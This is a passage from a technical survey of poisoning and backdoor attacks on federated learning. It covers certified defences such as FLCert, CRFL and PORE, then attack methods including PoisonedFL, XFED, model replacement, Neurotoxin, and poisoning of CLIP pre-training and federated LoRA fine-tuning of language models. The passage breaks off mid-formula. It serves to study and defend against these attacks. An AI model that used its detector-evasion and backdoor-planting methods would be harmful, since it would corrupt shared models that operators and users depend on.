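All these guarantees concern averages over honest data, and a backdoor can leave an average almost unchanged. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 honest inputs and an attack raises the loss on those inputs from 0.1 to 10, the average loss rises by only about 0.001. A theorem that guarantees an average loss within 0.01 of the minimum therefore does not rule out this backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the average need not change, since many settings of a neural network's parameters can fit the same data equally well. Convergence to a small gradient does not rule out a backdoor either, because the gradient is computed from the same average. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as "orthogonal" to the attacks they analyse, and call them an open challenge when clients' data differ.

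The theorems also assume that the maximum number of malicious clients, $f$, is known. If the server underestimates it, the protection can disappear. In the example, if two clients send −20 and the trimmed mean still cuts only one value from each end, one −20 remains and the result is −4.25. If the server overestimates $f$, it discards more honest updates, and clients with unusual data are the most likely to lose their influence. An attacker who can register many false clients can exceed any fixed $f$. Karimireddy and colleagues propose registering participants in advance, which is easier for ten hospitals than for an app that anyone can install.

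When the server selects clients at random, the limit on malicious clients has to hold in each round, not just in the population. Suppose 1% of all phones are malicious, and the server picks 100 per round and drops the five highest and five lowest values of each parameter. About five of every 10,000 rounds will include six or more malicious phones. In such a round, at least one malicious value can survive the trimming and move a parameter by any amount.

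The server also has to be able to compute the rule. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and mixing all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *centred clipping*, which they consider compatible with secure aggregation. It starts from the previous round's result, moves any update that is further than a set distance from it back to that distance, and then averages the updates. Their proof covers malicious shares of up to 10%, but its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce. If the clients do the clipping themselves, the server also needs a way to check that malicious clients have done it. Attackers can also design their updates around whichever rule the server uses, and the proven limits on the damage apply only while the theorems' assumptions hold.

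## Defences that certify individual predictions and recommendations

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular output of a model. The budget may be a number of malicious clients, fake accounts or altered labels. A bound on the model's average loss does not provide this guarantee for individual outputs. Because certificates apply to individual outputs, they can cover backdoors. If a certificate holds for an image that carries a trigger, attackers within the budget have not changed the label the model predicts for it.

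### Voting among separately trained models

The simplest certificates come from training many models and limiting how many an attacker can influence. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into disjoint groups, trains one model per group and chooses each label by a vote among the models. A malicious client can send any update, but it affects only its own group's model.

Suppose there are 100 groups and, without an attack, 60 models label an image "cat", 30 label it "dog" and 10 choose something else. In the worst case, every malicious client belongs to a different group and turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap by two. Fourteen malicious clients leave a vote of 46 to 44, and fifteen produce a tie. FLCert breaks ties by a fixed order of labels, so the certificate covers 15 malicious clients if "cat" comes first and 14 if "dog" does. With $n_y$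 votes for the winner and $n_z$ for the runner-up, the certified number is

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

An operator sees only the votes from the real training run, which attackers may already have poisoned. The argument still holds, because removing the attackers would also change at most one vote per malicious client. If the observed vote is 60 to 30, then 14 malicious clients cannot have altered the result.

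The proof requires each group's training to be repeatable, so that a group without malicious clients produces the same model whatever happens in other groups. Cao and colleagues achieve this by fixing the random seed. The server assigns clients to groups by a hash of their user IDs, which clients cannot change after registering. The certificate is the best possible without further assumptions about how the groups train.

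An earlier version draws the groups at random, so that they overlap. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and each group has $k$ members, the fraction of possible groups that contain no malicious client is

$$q = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The label is safe if the winner's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2(1-q)$. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of 10, $q$ is about 0.82 and the required gap is about 0.37, so a vote of 69% to 31% is enough. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trained 500 such models on the MNIST handwritten digits and reached a *certified accuracy* of 88% with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. This means that the ensemble labelled 88% of the test images correctly with a certificate covering at least 20 malicious clients, so no attack by 20 clients can push accuracy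 below 88%. When the clients' data differed strongly, certified accuracy was 83% for 10 malicious clients.

Even 100 clients can form 17 trillion groups of ten, far too many to train a model for each. Cao and colleagues therefore estimate the vote shares from a sample, cautiously enough that the chance of any wrong certificate in the whole test set is at most 0.1%. This caution limits how many malicious clients a certificate can cover. If all 500 sampled models agree on a digit, the lower bound on agreement among all possible models is only 96.8%. That is enough to certify the prediction against at most 60 malicious clients, and certified accuracy in the experiment fell to zero at 61.

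A second dataset contained phone sensor readings from 30 people, each treated as a client, and the groups were pairs of clients. Nine malicious clients belong to 225 of the 435 possible pairs. Since that is more than half, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the result, however many pairs are sampled.

Dividing clients into smaller groups lets the defence tolerate more attackers. In FLCert, 500 disjoint groups of about two clients each gave a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, or about 74% when the data was unevenly distributed. However, a model trained on two clients' data is less accurate than one trained on everyone's, so using more groups lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

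FLCert need not give clients more work, because a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with roughly 1,000 for a single shared model. With the same work per client as ordinary training, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 73% on the uneven data, close to its maximum. However, the operator must store 500 models and query all of them for every prediction.

Voting is poorly suited to large phone networks because the certified number of malicious clients cannot exceed half the number of groups. Certifying against 100,000 malicious phones, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for a very large app, would require training at least 200,000 separate models. Voting also works poorly for ten hospitals, because each group would contain only one or two of them and the models would lose most of the benefit of pooling data.

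### Certificates from added noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, keep a single shared model and use noise to hide the attackers' effect on it:

1. In every round except the last, the server averages the updates, shrinks the model's parameter vector if its length exceeds a limit $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. In the last round it only shrinks the vector.
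2. After training, the server makes 1,000 copies of the model and adds fresh noise to each.
3. The copies vote on the label.

If poisoned and clean training lead to parameters that are close together compared with the noise, the two sets of noisy copies are almost indistinguishable and vote almost identically. The proof turns this into a certified radius, the largest change to the training examples that cannot alter the winning label. For $R$ identical attackers it is

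$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\, R L a} \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1\right)}} .$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's vote share and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes with the data. The attacker's leverage $a$ is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it multiplies its update, its number of local steps, its step size and the poisoned share of its batches. If the vote shares stay the same, doubling the number of attackers halves the radius.

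The product in the denominator runs over the rounds after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every factor is below 1, so in theory enough clean training after the attack makes the radius arbitrarily large. The effect disappears at practical settings. Cao and colleagues list CRFL's defaults as $\rho = 15$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, which put each factor so close to 1 that an ordinary computer cannot represent the difference. Xie and colleagues found in their own tests that the largest certified radius did not grow with more rounds.

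CRFL's assumptions are much more restrictive than those of voting. The attackers must all strike in the same round and train on clean data in every other round. The loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and the experiments used logistic regression. The value of $L$ in those experiments covers only changes to inputs, whereas a typical backdoor also changes labels. Most importantly, the certificate holds only if the attackers alter their data within a set limit, and nothing forces a malicious client to stay within it. Cao and colleagues therefore put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero once a single client is malicious.

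Differential privacy uses noise to give a certificate without that last restriction. It is a standard for preventing a trained model from revealing too much about any one person. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from the data $D$. The procedure is client-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two sets of clients that differ in one client, with data $D$ and $D'$, and for any set $E$ of possible models,

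$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta .$$

The server achieves this by shrinking any client's update that exceeds a set length and adding Gaussian noise to the sum. If one client can barely affect the distribution of trained models, then neither can one malicious client, whatever it sends. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved that the predicted label cannot change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

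$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta},$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the average confidences in the top label and the runner-up. If these are 0.8 and 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, $K$ is about $1.04/\varepsilon$. The certificate then covers two malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and ten at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model less sure of its answers. If the confidences at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ fell to 0.3 and 0.2, the certificate would again cover only two. In their experiments, moderately strong privacy gave better certificates than very strong privacy, and greater differences between clients' data reduced the number of attackers that the model could tolerate.

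$F_A$ and $F_B$ are averages over the randomness of training, so the certified label is the one that many training runs would favour on average. An operator who has trained only one model has a single draw from that distribution, and that model may predict a different label.

A second guarantee limits how well an attack can succeed. A backdoor attacker wants the model to have a low loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen label. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ malicious clients cannot reduce the expected value of this loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. For example, two malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ cannot reduce it below about 37% of that value. Stronger privacy always improves this guarantee, but it weakens quickly as attackers are added.

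Xie and colleagues note that Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri already use differentially private federated learning, so developers have experience with the mechanism. Certifying predictions at that scale would require far stricter privacy settings. In the example with confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, covering 100,000 phones would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001.

### The cost in accuracy

Certified defences lower accuracy even when there is no attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 1,000 clients with differing data. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the random-subset ensemble 74.2% and CRFL 64.1%. The trimmed mean, which has a convergence guarantee but no certificate for individual predictions, matched plain averaging, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. Given the accuracy loss and the memory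 each client needs to hold many models, they judged certified defences impractical for production and left them out of later tests.

CRFL can reduce accuracy even more when the operator adds enough noise to stop a strong attack. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that the noise that neutralised one backdoor attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

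### Guarantees for recommendation lists

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies only part of a recommendation list, because a certificate for the whole list would fail if fake users could change even one item. A recommender is *$(e, r)$-provably robust* for a user if at least $r$ of the $N$ recommended items come from a chosen set, whatever ratings up to $e$ fake users submit. If the chosen set is the list that the user would have received without an attack, at least $r$ of the original recommendations remain. If the set consists of films that the user rated but that were left out of training, $r/N$ is a certified minimum for precision, the share of recommended items that are among those films. For example, with $r = 3$ and $N = 10$, precision cannot fall below 30%.

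PORE repeatedly draws a random sample of $s$ users, trains a recommender on their ratings alone and records the $N'$ items that it recommends to each of them. The final list for a user contains the $N$ items that appeared most often. The number $r$, which Jia and colleagues call the *certified intersection size*, comes from three steps:

1. Estimate how often each item appears, with a cautious lower bound for items in the chosen set and a cautious upper bound for all others.
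2. Assume the worst about every sample that contains a fake user, namely that it yields no recommendations from the chosen set and as many as possible for its rivals.
3. Find the largest $r$ for which the attacker still cannot push $N - r + 1$ rivals above the $r$-th strongest item in the chosen set.

Each fake user can contaminate many samples, which limits what PORE can certify. Jia and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings from 943 users, with samples of 200 users, lists of ten films and one recommendation from each trained model. With ten fake users, only about 9.5% of the samples that include a given user are free of fake ones. If the models trained on these clean samples all recommend the same film to that user, an attacker must raise ten rivals above it to push it off the list. Dividing the other 90.5% of the samples among ten rivals gives each about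 9.1%, so the film stays. An eleventh fake user reduces the clean share to 7.5% and gives each rival 9.3%, so the film may drop out. At these settings, PORE therefore cannot certify even one item against more than ten fake users, about 1% of the genuine total. The same calculation for MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, gives a limit of 27 fake users, or 0.4%.

Smaller samples would extend these limits, but each recommender would then learn from fewer people. PORE's certificates are still stronger than those from an earlier voting method for classifiers, which treats each rival separately and so does not account for the attacker having to divide the poisoned samples among several. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, the earlier method could not certify any recommendations against even one fake user.

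Voting had little effect on the quality of recommendations without an attack, as the precision of ten-item lists shows:

| Dataset and base method | Single recommender | PORE ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k, Bayesian personalised ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, Bayesian personalised ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

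The item-based method recommends items similar to those a user already rated highly, while Bayesian personalised ranking trains a model to rank items a user chose above those they did not. The main drawback is the amount of computation, as Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders by default. Their procedure also calculates $r$ from a clean set of ratings, which a platform that suspects fake accounts may not have.

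PORE's guarantee covers untargeted attacks but not promotion attacks. A seller promoting one product needs only one place on each user's list. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of every user's ten original recommendations will remain, the promoted product could take the tenth place on every list and reach a hit ratio of 100%. Jia and colleagues leave open how to prove an upper limit on the number of users who see a promoted item.

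### Pre-trained encoders and poisoned labels

Voting loses accuracy because each model learns from little data, and a good encoder reduces the amount of data each model needs. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on STL10, a set of photographs with 5,000 labelled training images. They used *bagging*, which trains each model on a random subset of the labelled images and combines the models' predictions by vote. With deep networks trained from scratch, the ensemble was 55.9% accurate, and its correct predictions were certified to withstand an average of 2.8 poisoned training examples. Replacing those networks with simple classifiers on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder raised the accuracy to 97.9% and the certified average to 68.8 examples.

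The encoder already places similar images close together, so even a small labelled subset is enough to train an accurate classifier. Most of the classifiers therefore agree, and the attacker must corrupt many more of them to change the result.

This reasoning fails if someone has poisoned the encoder. Every classifier in the ensemble uses it, so a backdoor in the encoder can change all their votes at once without altering any labelled examples. Liu and colleagues assume a clean encoder and leave attacks on pre-training out of scope. Yet *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) had already shown that poisoning 0.01% of the image-text pairs was enough for many backdoors in models like CLIP. The certificate of 68.8 examples therefore depends on uncertified web data.

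A limited search of the literature found no certificate that covers poisoned self-supervised pre-training. Extending the voting method to it would be very demanding, because the operator would have to divide the pre-training data into separate parts and train an encoder on each. Tolerating $m$ poisoned pairs would take at least $2m$ encoders. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* found that poisoning 0.0001% of the data was enough for some targeted attacks, or 400 pairs for CLIP. A certificate against 400 poisoned pairs would need at least 800 encoders, each trained on no more than 500,000 pairs instead of 400 million.

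Certification has advanced further for attacks that change only labels. One existing method learns features from all the images without using their labels, divides the labelled images into disjoint parts and trains a classifier on each part. Its certificate assumes that a single changed label can change a classifier's vote, just as FLCert assumes that one malicious client can control a group. That assumption is reasonable for a client that can send any update, but far too pessimistic for one wrong label among thousands.

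Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate the smallest number of label changes that would switch each classifier's vote to each other class. They then find the combination of switches that would change the ensemble's answer with the fewest label changes. Suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3, a tie leaves the answer unchanged, and each of the seven needs at least 40 changed labels to switch. The attacker has to switch three of them, which takes at least 120 changes, so the prediction is safe against 119. The older certificate would cover only two changes, because it is based on the assumption that one changed label can switch a classifier.

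Finding these smallest numbers exactly used to be practical only for a few hundred training images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues made it feasible for standard image datasets by analysing infinitely wide neural networks, whose training follows the same equations as kernel methods, a simpler and well-understood class. On CIFAR-10, the median prediction of an ensemble with ten parts could withstand up to 26.5% more label changes than the older certificate proved for an ensemble with 1,000 parts. Strong certificates may therefore not require dividing the data so finely, and fine division is the main reason voting reduces accuracy.

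These exact results apply to infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use a looser bound on how far poisoned labels can shift the parameters. They also assume that the attacker has not altered the images, including any unlabelled ones used to train an encoder, so the certificates do not cover an attacker who adds a trigger to an image. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work in federated learning could make a similar improvement by using knowledge of how each group trains, instead of assuming that one malicious client always controls its group's vote.

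## Laboratory attacks on federated learning

Early robust aggregation rules, such as Krum and the trimmed mean, discard updates that look extreme, so most untargeted attacks since 2019 have relied on updates that look ordinary.

### Shifts within the natural spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, hid malicious updates within the natural spread of honest ones. Their malicious clients all send the same update, whose value for parameter $j$ is $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attacker picks $z$ so that $s$ honest clients probably lie even further out. If the malicious clients and these $s$ clients make up a majority, the median cannot fall closer to the honest mean than the malicious value. In the form that *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) gives, $z$ is the largest number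 for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}, \qquad s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f .$$

With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, $s$ is 14 and the fraction is 24/38, or 0.63, which allows a shift of about 0.34 standard deviations in every parameter. The preprint by Baruch and colleagues computes the fraction over all 50 clients instead of the 38 honest ones, which raises the limit to 0.58 standard deviations. Both versions allow much larger shifts when the attackers are close to a majority. With 24 malicious clients, the limits are 1.43 and 1.75 standard deviations, respectively.

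The same update can also defeat Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Suppose honest values vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2\sigma^2 d$. A malicious update shifted by one standard deviation from the honest mean in every parameter is about as far from each honest update, but at zero distance from the other malicious copies. With 51 clients and $f = 12$, Krum scores each update by adding its 37 smallest squared distances. An honest update scores about $74\sigma^2 d$ and a malicious one about $52\sigma^2 d$, so Krum selects the malicious update.

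Baruch and colleagues simulated 51 clients whose data came from a common source. The attacker saw only its own clients' data and used it to estimate the mean and spread of the honest clients' updates. On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. The attack removed 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging lost the least because it diluted the shift to a fifth of its size.

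These shifts were larger than the formula allows for so few malicious clients. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the formula's shift was ineffective in cross-silo simulations, and its experiments used a larger one chosen by trial. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the attack's strength. It describes what the median will let through in one round, but the damage depends on how the shifts add up over training. Client momentum, which averages out the noise in honest clients' updates but not a steady push, addresses this accumulation.

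### Reversing the direction of progress

Training makes progress while the server's step points broadly the same way as the average of the honest clients' updates, meaning that their inner product is positive. In *inner-product manipulation*, the malicious clients send a small negative multiple of that average. Late in training, the average is small compared with the differences between clients' updates, so the malicious updates lie near the centre of the group.

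Suppose five honest clients send updates of −1.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 for one parameter, which average 0.1. If two attackers each send −0.1, the median of the seven values is −0.1, and a server that uses the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Four of the five honest values are further from the honest average than the malicious ones. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) proved in *Fall of Empires* that such manipulation can defeat both the coordinate-wise median and Krum, and confirmed this in experiments. The attacker has to know or estimate the honest average.

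*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) notes that both attacks use the same scale throughout training. A fixed scale makes them too weak when honest clients' updates differ widely and too easy to detect when those updates are similar.

### Attacks optimised against the server's test

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead searched in every round for the most damaging update that the aggregation rule would accept. In their standard simulation, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. To attack Krum, they moved one update against the direction of honest training, as far as possible while Krum still selected it, and placed the other malicious updates close by to serve as its neighbours. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the rule and all honest updates, while in a weaker one the attacker estimates the honest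 updates from the compromised clients.

Their attack on the trimmed mean works even though the server discards every malicious value. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes a version that places these values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If 20 of 100 values are malicious and lie this far above the mean, the server trims all 20 from the top, but it also trims the 20 lowest honest values from the bottom. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations too high.

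The *Min-Max* and *Min-Sum* attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, do not depend on a particular aggregation rule. The attacker starts at the average of the honest updates and moves away in a harmful direction. *SoK* (2025) lists the usual directions: opposite to the average, opposite to its signs, or along the standard deviations. In Min-Max, the attacker stops when the distance to the furthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the attacker stops when the sum of squared distances to all honest updates equals the same sum for the most isolated honest client.

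A distance test that rejects a Min-Max update would therefore risk rejecting some honest clients too. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, the largest distance between two of them is about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. The attacker can then move about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the average, or one standard deviation in every parameter. That is about three times the shift that Baruch and colleagues' formula allows with 12 malicious clients among 50. The attacker tends to be able to move further when clients' data differ more.

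### Keeping the same direction across rounds

An attacker that changes the direction of its malicious updates in every round may cancel their effect. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how often the malicious value for a parameter changed sign from one round to the next. They tested the Fang attack on MNIST with a server that combined updates using a trimmed mean. During most of the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs flipped per round, and the model's error was high. The flipping rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

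The PoisonedFL attack assigns each parameter a random direction, up or down, at the start and keeps that direction throughout. Moving a network far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the honest clients' data. The attacker sets the relative sizes of the changes based on how the shared model changed in the previous round, which makes the malicious updates similar in size to honest ones.

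The attacker can also tell from the shared model whether the server is filtering out the attacker's updates. In a model with a million parameters, the recent changes to about 500,000 of them would match the attacker's chosen signs by chance, with a standard deviation of 500. About 1,200 additional matches would be significant at the 1% level. If the surplus is smaller than that, the attacker reduces the size of its updates.

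Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one sixth of the clients were malicious. The server picked 10% of the clients in each round. PoisonedFL had access only to the shared model, while the older attacks in the comparison had access to every genuine client's update. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
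|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.2% | 34.9% | 72.1% | 95.0% | 50.9% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 54.6% | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 90.0% |

In this larger simulation, *A Little Is Enough* had almost no effect. PoisonedFL made the model no better than guessing in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and server method. It was less effective on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. There the Fang attack caused a higher error rate than PoisonedFL under the trimmed mean (70% against 54%), and the filtering method FLAME limited the error rate under PoisonedFL to 28%, up from 12%.

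PoisonedFL also raised the error of FLCert, the voting ensemble, from 37.9% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. This does not contradict FLCert's certificate, which would need at least 480 groups to cover 240 fake clients.

A server could try to detect the attack by checking for updates whose signs stay the same from round to round. Xie and colleagues designed such a detector, then adapted the attack to flip a small, random subset of the signs each round. The adapted attack evaded the detector and was almost as strong as the original.

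### Attackers that do not communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients have to share the same random direction. Mouri and colleagues designed an attack, XFED, that doesn't need this coordination. They imagine malware that infects many phones and runs separately on each one. Each infected client has access to its own data and the shared models it receives, but not to other clients' updates or details of the server's defence.

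Each infected client first computes the update it would have sent honestly, then shifts it in the opposite direction. Honest updates from different clients point in broadly the same direction, so the infected clients' shifts also align without any communication between them. Each infected client measures how much the shared model usually changes between rounds and keeps its shift within that normal range.

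Mouri and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious. In the smaller simulations every client took part in every round. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, they simulated 50,000 clients and selected 500 per round. Except in the human-activity data, where each of 30 people was a client, the clients' data came from a common source. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for the stronger of the two XFED variants:

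| Dataset and number of clients | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 81.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.2 | 7.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40 | 55.3 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 9.9 | 67.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 21.9 | 67.5 | 8.8 |
| Purchase, 100 | 67.5 | 36.3 | 43.4 | 17.5 | 52.9 | 8.8 |
| Human activity, 30 | 60.1 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 56.2 | 1.8 |
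| EMNIST, 50,000 | 60.9 | 14.4 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 68.0 | 1.8 |

FLAME removes updates it identifies as outliers and averages the rest. XFED's updates stay just inside the normal range, so most pass the filter and enter the average at full strength. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum limit the damage better, but a loss of 10 to 50 points is still severe.

FLTrust withstood the attacks best. Its server keeps a small set of clean examples, computes an update from them and gives less weight to clients whose updates point in a different direction from its own. Mouri and colleagues used 100 clean examples. When they drew these examples unevenly from the classes of the Purchase data, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. The defence therefore requires the server to collect representative data, which federated learning is meant to make unnecessary.

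Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats earlier attacks in almost all cases, but their results against the standard aggregation rules are mixed. The Fang attack removed 21.3 points under the trimmed mean on MNIST, compared with XFED's 15.2, and PoisonedFL removed 38.2 points under the median on CIFAR-10, compared with XFED's 26.1. XFED's clearest advantage is against outlier filters such as FLAME.

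The two teams also disagree about PoisonedFL. Xie and colleagues reported that it raised MNIST error from 2.1% to 75.3% under Multi-Krum and from 3.4% to 88.7% under FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues measured accuracy losses of only 4.7 and 7.2 points. They attribute the weaker performance to PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its settings and its poor fit to cross-silo training. The length of training may also matter, since PoisonedFL relies on its effects accumulating over many rounds. Mouri and colleagues trained on MNIST for 275 rounds, while Xie and colleagues trained for more than 2,000. The two teams also used different networks and distributed the data differently, so a single result from either one is weak evidence of how the attack would perform elsewhere.

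An attack is easier to run if the malicious clients do not have to coordinate, but this does not reduce the number of devices it needs. XFED defeated five defences on MNIST when 5% of clients were malicious. Researchers dispute whether an attacker could control even that share of a large phone network.

### Backdoors

In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced *model replacement*, in which a malicious client overwrites the shared model with its own. They write the server's step as

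$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i (w^i - w_t),$$

where $n$ is the total number of clients, $w^i$ is the model from client $i$, the sum runs over the clients selected in the round, and $\eta$ is the server's step size. Suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that contains a backdoor. It sends the update $(n/\eta)(X - w_t)$. The server multiplies this by $\eta/n$, which cancels the scaling and adds $X - w_t$ to the current model. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the new shared model is close to $X$.

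The experiments used plain averaging, and the attacker knew the shared model and its own data. One task was image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The attacker made the model label cars with certain features, such as green paint, as birds. The other task was word prediction with about 80,000 clients. A single malicious update could immediately raise the backdoor's success rate to 100%. In the word-prediction task, eight malicious clients, 0.01% of the total, were enough for a 50% success rate, compared with 400 for data poisoning.

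Limiting update length easily blocks such a large update, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained the backdoored model with a penalty for moving too far from the shared one. Baruch and colleagues tightened this penalty by measuring each parameter's change against the spread among honest clients. With 12 malicious clients among 51 and a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, they planted a backdoor activated by a small bright square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% under the three robust rules. On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost every time under those rules, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

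*DBA*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), splits the trigger among several malicious clients. Each client trains on images that carry only its own fragment, and the attacker later shows the model the complete pattern. In the image experiments, the attacker controlled the training and updates of 4 of 100 clients. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, the split trigger still worked on 89% of inputs, compared with 21% for a single trigger that all the malicious clients shared.

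An attacker can also plant a backdoor without an artificial trigger. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used *edge-case* inputs, which are natural but rare. In one test with 200 clients, they taught a CIFAR-10 model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, with one malicious client taking part every ten rounds. The attacker needed the shared model and a small collection of suitable pictures. Few honest clients have such pictures, so honest training does little to correct the error. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely include such pictures either. When the attacker also kept its model close to the shared one, the backdoor got past several robust aggregation rules, including Krum.

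Backdoors usually fade once the attacker stops participating, because honest clients keep changing the parameters that store them. *Neurotoxin*, by Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), makes them last longer. The attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the latest update to the shared model and stores the backdoor in the others, which honest clients seldom change much. In simulations of ten language and image tasks, a malicious client took part for a limited number of rounds and then stopped. It could see the shared model but not the individual updates from honest clients. Neurotoxin roughly doubled the number of rounds the backdoors survived. This weakens the hope behind noise-based certificates that clean training after an attack will remove its effects.

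### Fine-tuning language models together

Large language models have too many parameters for most clients to train or send. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product $AB$ of a tall, narrow matrix $A$ and a short, wide matrix $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

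In FedIT, a federated version of LoRA, the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that checking $A$ and $B$ separately does not check their product. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and honest values of both $A$ and $B$ average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A malicious client sends −0.1 for $A$ and 0.3 for $B$. Both are two standard deviations from the mean, so they pass a limit of 2.5 standard deviations. Their product is −0.03, while the product of the honest averages is 0.01, so the client's correction has the opposite sign and is three times as large.

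The server's averaging weakens this effect. Let $A_h$ and $B_h$ be the honest averages, $A_m$ and $B_m$ the malicious ones, and $\alpha$ the malicious share. The model receives

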